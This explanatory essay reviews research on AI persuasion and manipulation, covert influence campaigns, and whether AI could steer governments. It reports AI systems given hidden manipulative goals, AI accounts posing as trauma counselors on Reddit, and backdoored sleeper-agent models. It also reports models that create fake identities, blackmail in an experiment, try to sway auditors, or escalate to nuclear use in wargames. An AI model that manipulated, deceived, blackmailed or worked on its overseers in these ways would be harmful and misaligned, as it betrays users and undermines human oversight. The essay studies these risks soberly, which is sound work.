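A chatbot that changes somebody's mind with relevant and accurate evidence has persuaded but not manipulated them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favored one side.

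The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior, including their decisions about real money. But how often it used these tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a company cannot judge a model's influence by counting manipulative tactics in its transcripts. Results also differed between topics and countries, so findings from the many studies that tested only British people on politics may not hold elsewhere or on other topics.

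Models often say false things while persuading. In the *Science* study, an automated checker rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Claims were less accurate in the more persuasive settings. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

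The falsehoods do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Models may make false claims because they have to produce many facts and run out of true ones.

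Lin's chatbots were instructed to stick to facts, yet those arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more false statements in all three countries. The researchers could measure these errors but not whether any were deliberate, so they were not necessarily lies. Clearer evidence of deception comes from outside persuasion research, in AISI's hacking test, where Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities.

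Even accurate claims can bypass a person's judgment if there are too many of them. A participant who was given 37 claims in 14 minutes faced a new one about every 23 seconds and had no realistic chance to check them. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on whether the person was weighing the evidence or giving in to its volume, and none of these experiments can show which happened.

### Paid attention and one-sided arguments

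Nearly all the participants were paid to take part. Getting people to start a conversation is harder outside a survey, where most would close the window when a stranger began arguing for a higher pension age. But participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges with full pay and stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting once it had started.

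Participants also heard only one side. The 2026 study compared AI with human experts, but the two never argued in front of the same person. In a real campaign, someone who talks to one side's chatbot may also hear from the other side's, and from friends and newspapers. If both sides have equally good AI, much of the effect could cancel out. The experiments measure the effect of unopposed persuasion, which is closer to the maximum effect than to the usual one.

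Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system could try to influence the people whose job is to audit it. For the risk of AI escaping control, these auditors may be a more important audience than voters. Unlike a survey participant, an auditor knows the subject, has colleagues to consult and has reason to be suspicious. But she also has to pay attention to the system for hours, and it may need to convince only her. Researchers have not yet tested the AI that debated the champions on an auditor.

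## Whether AI could manipulate whole populations

The persuasion experiments had a guaranteed audience, but a real campaign has to reach voters and then get them to accept its message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate steps when comparing the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion guarantees that participants see the message and measures only what happens afterwards. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of voters leaves out both steps, as well as competing messages and the fading of the effect over time.

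### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested the effect of a biased chatbot on people who could talk to it about whatever they liked. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

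The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

The covert chatbot changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the direction it argued (95 percent confidence interval -1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a broader measure combining three questions, the covert effect was just distinguishable from zero and about a tenth as large as the open one. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

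One reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had occasion to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. It typically wrote 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

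But a lack of openings doesn't fully explain the small effect. Adjusting for the people who never encountered the argument doubles the estimated effect, but it is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

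Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but the company would then be easier to catch.

The experiment doesn't show how much a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive. On the other hand, they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and steered them toward economics, so ordinary use would probably offer fewer chances to influence people.

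### Reaching one person in twenty

Suppose a campaign persuades 5 percent of adults to sit through one openly persuasive argument from a chatbot, and this moves their average opinion by 21 points. The average across all adults would then move by 21 × 0.05, or 1.05 points. A company that secretly biased a chatbot used by the entire country would have about the same effect, moving the average by about 1 point.

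The comparison assumes that the people reached would respond like the participants in the experiment, but people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged and harder to persuade. The comparison also assumes that everyone would use the biased chatbot as much as people who were paid to use it, and that no rival campaign would respond. In the experiment, each person heard the case against their own view, whereas a real campaign would also reach people who already agreed with it, which would reduce both figures.

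The assumption about time matters most. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. In the contest between AI and debate champions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate, the campaign would have to reach about one adult in three, instead of one in twenty, to keep average opinion 1 point higher for that long.

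A shift of 1 point can still decide an election. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 2 points, and in 2024 Donald Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania each by less than that. But the true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work less well in a contest as prominent as a presidential election, because voters have firmer opinions about it.

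### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. Some accounts posed as a counselor for trauma victims, a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement and a survivor of sexual assault, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported.

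Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. By this measure, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, according to a draft of the study described in VICE's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. Users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, according to iAfrica's report on the draft.

The researchers had not asked the users for consent, and they falsely told the AI models that the users had consented. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead investigator a warning, according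 to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Outsiders cannot properly check the comparison with human comments without a published study. The forum was also unusually favorable to persuasion, because its members go there to have their opinions challenged. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can pass as people for months than that they could persuade a population. It was also manipulation in the ordinary sense, since a reader who trusted a trauma counselor's claimed experience was relying on something false.

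### Influence campaigns and their audiences

Governments already use AI in covert propaganda. The most detailed accounts come from OpenAI, which bans the ChatGPT accounts involved and publishes what it finds. In October 2025 it published *Operation “Stop News”*, about a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, and *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”*, about a Chinese one concerned largely with the South China Sea.

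OpenAI rated some of the campaigns it found in 2026 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its operators' own accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the Chinese campaigns below, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the fake institute. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes the other two.

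| Campaign and origin | What the operators used AI for | Measured reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (China) | Comments and images blaming data centers for electricity prices | Little genuine engagement |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy | Little or no engagement on most posts; category one |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a fake institute | Few views on typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each; low category three |
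| Social Research Center (Russia) | Fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Some claims prompted fact-checks and official denials |
| Seven invented journalists (Iran) | Improving articles, writing to editors, social media comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; few reactions to the comments |

None of these figures measures whether people changed their opinions. One outlet that published articles by the invented journalists had nearly two million Facebook followers, but nobody knows how many people read the articles.

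The campaigns that got furthest relied on more than AI-written posts. The Social Research Center hired people in Latin America who apparently did honest research without knowing that Russians were behind it, and the Iranian operators reached readers through established publications. OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Its investigator Ben Nimmo had similarly told Michigan Public (2024) two years earlier that AI helps propagandists produce more material but does not solve their main problem, which is getting it in front of people in a credible way.

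These reports probably miss some of the best campaigns, because a company can investigate only the use of its own models and may not detect a campaign that hides well. OpenAI notes that one Chinese strategy favors open-weight models running on the operators' own computers, where no American company can see what they produce. Safeguards on commercial models are also imperfect. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that two Claude models responded appropriately 90 and 94 percent of the time in simulated influence campaigns.

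In every documented campaign, people chose the goal and used AI to pursue it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise lists state propaganda institutions, criminals and politically motivated individuals among those who misused Claude. The closest case of an AI doing something similar unprompted is the British hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake supporters, but only to pressure one software maintainer.

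### The 2026 midterms

Much of the AI used in the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026 was in plain view. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considered this almost certainly an undercount, because AI is hard to detect. Dale Leal noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that no federal rules governed the practice. Advertisers can also buy an audience, and most covert campaigns fail for lack of one.

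*How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative group in Texas released AI-generated advertisements that distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. Talarico was one of the candidates most often targeted that year with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, but he won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) cites his victory in describing how little the advertisements achieved. His victory shows that they did not decide the race, but he might have won by more without them.

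Experts also worry that fakes could make people doubt what is real, according to Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Chatbots are not yet much help in spotting fakes. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, found that popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

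Voters also brought their own questions to chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent (roughly 25 conversations) asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that on Election Day, about 10 percent of conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting.

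A small share of conversations can still involve many people. At the September rate, someone who had 100 conversations before the election would have about a 1 percent chance of asking how to vote at least once. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race. People mostly wanted information from Claude, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judges or ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about those contests, and the psychedelics experiment in Massachusetts suggests that AI is most persuasive on such questions.

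### Fake crowds

A propagandist might also distort public debate by making a rare opinion look common, rather than by persuading people one at a time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time, coordinate toward a shared aim, vary their wording and adapt to replies with little human supervision. Such accounts could join many communities and create a false impression of agreement. People often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to believe, so this impression could then change real opinions.

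Suppose 20 active members of a town's online forum oppose a new power station and 10 support it. If 15 fake members join to support it, supporters appear to lead 25 to 20, though nobody has changed their mind. A council member who reads the forum would misjudge what residents want. The same 15 accounts would make no difference in a national debate among millions, so small communities are easier targets.

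Fake accounts also make a crowd's combined opinion less reliable. A crowd's average guess can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently, and one operator can use a hundred accounts to make a single opinion look like a hundred separate ones.

Russia's Internet Research Agency tried a version of this with human workers in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues report the results, which are the best evidence against the swarm argument. Only 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human workers were slow and expensive, and that AI could remove those limits. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a survey of voting intentions might miss.

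Cheaper labor does not guarantee an audience, and the campaigns of 2026 mostly struggled to get attention even with AI. Social media companies can look for accounts that act together, but their incentives are mixed. Fake activity inflates the engagement figures that earn them money, but too much of it could drive real users away. Some people may also retreat to smaller groups or trusted news outlets, where it would be harder for a swarm to look like the majority.

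Tests and incidents have shown parts of the threat. The Zurich accounts passed as people, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in large numbers, though for hacking rather than politics. No study has yet measured a swarm changing what a real community believes its members think, so the argument for population-wide effects has not been tested directly. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies that argument to Africa, also presents it as a plausible scenario.

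### Chatbots that people already rely on

More than a billion people use AI, so the companies behind the most popular chatbots already have an audience. Some people also treat a chatbot as a companion, and companions could be more persuasive than the chatbots in the experiments, which were new to the participants. In the eight-week study, the covert effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. No experiment described here has tested whether a chatbot could change the politics of someone who had used it as a companion for several years.

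Whoever controls such a chatbot could try to use that trust. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. A subtler change would be harder to spot, but the eight-week experiment suggests it would also persuade fewer people.

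Outsiders can also influence what chatbots say. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. American campaigners openly use milder methods. The left-wing group Run for Something has a service that tracks what chatbots say about candidates and recommends ways to change it, and a conservative group studies which sources chatbots cite.

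A misaligned model could also slant its answers without being instructed to, leaving its developer no suspicious prompt to find. No documented case of this involves a whole population. The slant would still appear in its answers, so auditors could look for it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the responses. That would work less well for AI companions, which adapt to each user and hold most of their conversations in private.

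## Whether AI could steer nations toward its own goals

To steer a nation toward its own goals, an AI would have to affect what the state does and have a goal that is its own. The second is harder to establish. A slanted chatbot could influence a government without changing any votes, if officials rely on its advice. Klare (2026) raises a stronger fear in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, an article in *The Nation*. He writes that superintelligent AI has "its own aspirations and preferences" and would owe no loyalty to its makers, and he treats the July attack on Hugging Face as a sign of this. But the agents in that attack were pursuing a test score and influenced no government.

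### Telling an AI's goals from its owner's

Suppose a ministry notices that its AI adviser keeps recommending looser rules for data centers. The company that supplies the adviser may have instructed it to, it may have learned from texts favorable to such rules, or it may be working toward more computing power for itself. The adviser's memos would look much the same in all three cases, so to tell which explanation is right, officials would have to look at how the system behaves when circumstances change.

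| What investigators might see | Bias left by training | People steering through the AI | The AI's own goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The slant disappears when engineers correct the system's instructions | Unlikely | Often | Unlikely |
| The slant serves an identifiable person or organization | Only by chance | Usually | Only by chance |
| When officials reject one proposal, the system finds another way to the same result | Unlikely | If told to | Likely |
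| The system hides its efforts from its owner | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

When Grok began bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI found altered instructions, which indicated that a person was responsible. A loyalty that somebody had secretly trained into a model would be much harder to identify. It would remain after the instructions were changed, and the model might hide it from nearly everyone at the company, so investigators could easily mistake it for the AI's own goal. They might need the training records to find out who was responsible.

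### Advice to leaders and officials

A model could steer a government if leaders ask it for advice, the advice consistently favors a particular outcome, and the leaders follow it despite objections from their staff and opponents.

Leaders and officials already consult AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and critics replied that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. A month later Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would handle public contracts. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened an AI platform, which at first ran Google's Gemini, to about three million military and civilian staff. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as entering defense and national-security work more generally. People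 chose to use AI in all these cases, and none is evidence that an AI system pushed a government toward the system's own goals.

Jensen's team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested whether models consistently favor certain actions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the team varied which country made the decision. Eight leading American and Chinese models chose from a fixed list of actions. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time, for about 380,000 answers in all. A model with a settled preference should give the same answer each time.

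In crises that could escalate, the models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs and chose something milder in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be strategically appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. An adviser whose answers change this much could hardly steer a state toward a fixed goal, though it could still cause a disaster.

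When asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should try to get them, every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time, with no significant difference between countries. If officials in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine all asked, they would almost certainly get the same answer. Training is enough to explain what looks like consistent political influence, because most governments and AI companies hold the same view.

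*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, found more consistency. When models chose between pairs of outcomes, the choices of larger models fitted a single ranking better. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth much more than lives in others, a preference its developer is unlikely to have intended. But neither study tested whether a model would work toward the outcomes it chose, which is very different from choosing them on a test.

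Bias would be harder to catch if everyone used the same model. Suppose five advisers each judge a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 94 percent of the time. If all five instead copy one model that is right 80 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 80 percent of the time, and their agreement will give the leader false confidence. A government could reduce this risk by consulting competing models, though Jensen's nuclear-weapons question shows that competing models can lean the same way.

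### Models as national leaders

In some simulated crises, models make the decisions themselves. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, one at a time, in a wargame where copies of the same model ran all eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. All five models are now several generations old.

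Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so the models could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one.

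At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

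These results look far more alarming than those of Jensen and colleagues, whose models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of their answers about escalation. Some of the gap comes from measuring nuclear use per game rather than per answer. A typical game in Payne's study contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The rest probably comes from the different models and the pressure of a long contest against an opponent who is also escalating.

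The strongest objection is that the games differ from real government. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The countries were fictional, a model could win by gaining territory, and in one scenario the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. A real leader has to deal with generals, allies and a legislature, and has a family that the missiles could reach. Payne also had no human players to compare with the models, so the games do not show whether people would have behaved better under the same rules. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

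Even if the results carried over to real crises, they would mainly show that AI gives dangerous advice when pursuing the goals people assign. GPT-5.2's restraint was the closest any model in Payne's games came to following goals of its own. In games without a deadline, it avoided escalation even as it lost territory, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Payne suspects that training had taught it to value restraint more than winning. A government that asked such a model how to win would get advice that favored restraint, though nobody had asked for that. But the restraint was not a stable goal, since GPT-5.2 escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six of eight.

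### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their governments even if no AI system tries to take it. In their account, states respond to citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator depends on people who can refuse to carry out his orders.

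If AI takes over most work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and run its offices and security forces with few people. It would then lose much less by ignoring the public. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens' cooperation.

Governments would have strong reasons to replace human officials with AI. AI officials would be cheaper and faster, and a country that insisted on human ones might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Obvious remedies might make things worse. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with regular payments, citizens would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

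Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to workers. American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure fits the theory, but the share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a country where workers still earn about half of all income is far from being able to do without them.

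Governments' dependence on AI suppliers is easier to observe. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to replace them. The delay shows that a government can already find it hard to stop using a particular model quickly, though the order shows that officials still believed they could stop. The dispute was between people, and there was no sign that Claude had influenced either side.

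The argument for gradual disempowerment has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also applies. Officials can also take a task back from AI if the results are bad. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

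If they are right, the result would be a passive loss of control rather than the active steering that campaigners usually warn about. Each AI system could follow its instructions while the government as a whole drifted away from what people want. That drift would still make active steering easier, because fewer people would be in a position to notice a misaligned system or refuse to cooperate with it.

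### A small group with an AI workforce

People who try to seize power usually need many others to cooperate. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force. Within hours, lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A few people at an AI company could keep sole access to a model that is much better than any other at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Or someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that the rest of the government trusts.

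In a plot based on hidden loyalties, an insider at an AI company would train a model to serve him in secret, and the model would pass the company's safety tests. It would then help train its successors, which would inherit the loyalty. The armed forces would adopt those successors, and at the chosen moment the systems would act for the insider.

Experiments support parts of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify the aim. The three teams with access to the model's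 weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A government that buys access to a commercial model has much the same access as the fourth team, unless it insists on more.

Neither experiment gave a model a political loyalty or tested whether such a loyalty could pass to successor models. The plan would also need an army that can fight without people, which no country has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend acting before that changes by auditing models for hidden loyalties, requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and giving several institutions access to the most capable models.

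In a coup of this kind, AI serves the plotters' goals, so even a successful coup would not show that AI had steered a state toward its own goals. But it could lead to that, because plotters who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to restrain the AI if it turned out to be misaligned. Unlike Cotra's scenario, in which hidden agents first take over an AI company, this one begins with people deliberately giving AI control of armed force.

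### Threats to infrastructure and nuclear weapons

An AI system could also try to coerce a government. It would need to gain control of something the country depends on, such as the power grid, and keep it while engineers tried to take it back. The coercion would work only if officials then decided that giving in was better than resisting.

People have attacked infrastructure with and without AI. The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote in November 2026 that criminals had used AI that year to attack water and power systems in several cities, but it did not name the cities. Keeping control of such systems is harder. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. A utility loses that option if it automates its equipment so fully that nobody can run it manually.

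A government may also refuse to give in. In 2022 a criminal group called Conti locked the computers of several Costa Rican government agencies, demanded millions of dollars and called for the government's overthrow. Costa Rica declared a national emergency and did not pay. Serious disruption therefore doesn't always make a government comply, though one case is little evidence of how a larger threat would end. The best-known evidence of AI using threats is Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which the target was a single fictional executive.

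Nuclear weapons would give an attacker far more leverage. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. RAND could not rule this out but found that it would be extremely difficult. An AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, access to critical physical systems, the ability to deceive people, and a way to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Steering a state requires much less, since the system could leave those people alive.

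RAND found the safeguards in nuclear command systems strict enough to stop AI for now. Those safeguards restrict who can launch a weapon, but they do much less to restrict what an adviser can tell the person who decides. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still shape the assessments and options those people see.

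*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (RAND, 2025) argues that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and because deterrence, institutions and human oversight restrain them. This argument relies on the restraint of human leaders, and the models in Payne's games showed much less restraint. It therefore weakens as leaders delegate more crisis decisions to AI.

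### How strong the evidence is for each step

There is no documented case of an AI system steering a state toward the AI's own goals. Some of the necessary steps have happened in the real world or in tests, but these mostly concern access and dependence. The evidence is weakest for the step in which an AI's own goals change what a government does.

| Step | Grade of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Leaders and officials consult AI | Observed in the world |
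| Models lean the same way on some political questions | Shown in controlled tests |
| A model's own lean changes a government's decision | Argued; no documented case |
| Governments find it hard to replace an AI supplier quickly | Observed, on a small scale |
| States stop needing their citizens' work and taxes | Argued without a direct test |
| A developer can hide a harmful behavior or aim in a model | Shown in controlled tests |
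| A small group replaces soldiers and officials with AI and seizes power | Argued without a direct test |
| People use AI to attack infrastructure | Observed in the world |
| An AI system forces a government to act by threatening it | Argued; no documented case |
| An AI system works toward a political goal that nobody gave it | Argued; no documented case |

An AI system that steered a government skillfully might leave few traces, so the lack of known cases does not prove that it has never happened. But the same is true of any secret influence, and it gives no reason to think that an AI has steered a government. Governments could make the lack of known cases more informative by recording the AI advice they receive and comparing it with their later decisions.

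### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

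In the same interview, Bessent said that people should be involved in *any* military decision AI makes, which is a much broader promise. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026).

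The two governments disagree about regulation. Trump rejected global rules for AI at the time of the summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Trump had called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax", Klare reports. Later that month he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government can prepare for a danger its leader publicly dismisses, so neither the remark nor the channel reliably shows what officials believe.

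The strongest official language came from China, where *Qiushi* published an essay on the global governance of AI on November 16. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It also warned that AI command systems leave commanders less time to decide, so an algorithm's error could quickly escalate a conflict.

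According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. The essay also served other purposes, criticizing unilateral export controls and praising a new international AI organization based in Shanghai.

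These statements are good evidence that people close to power in both countries take the loss of human control seriously enough to discuss it, but not that AI can steer a state. The *Qiushi* essay named no incident to support its warning about models escaping constraints, and Bessent gave no example of an AI system trying to start a military operation. Officials may know of classified cases, but they may also be reacting to the same public reports as everyone else.

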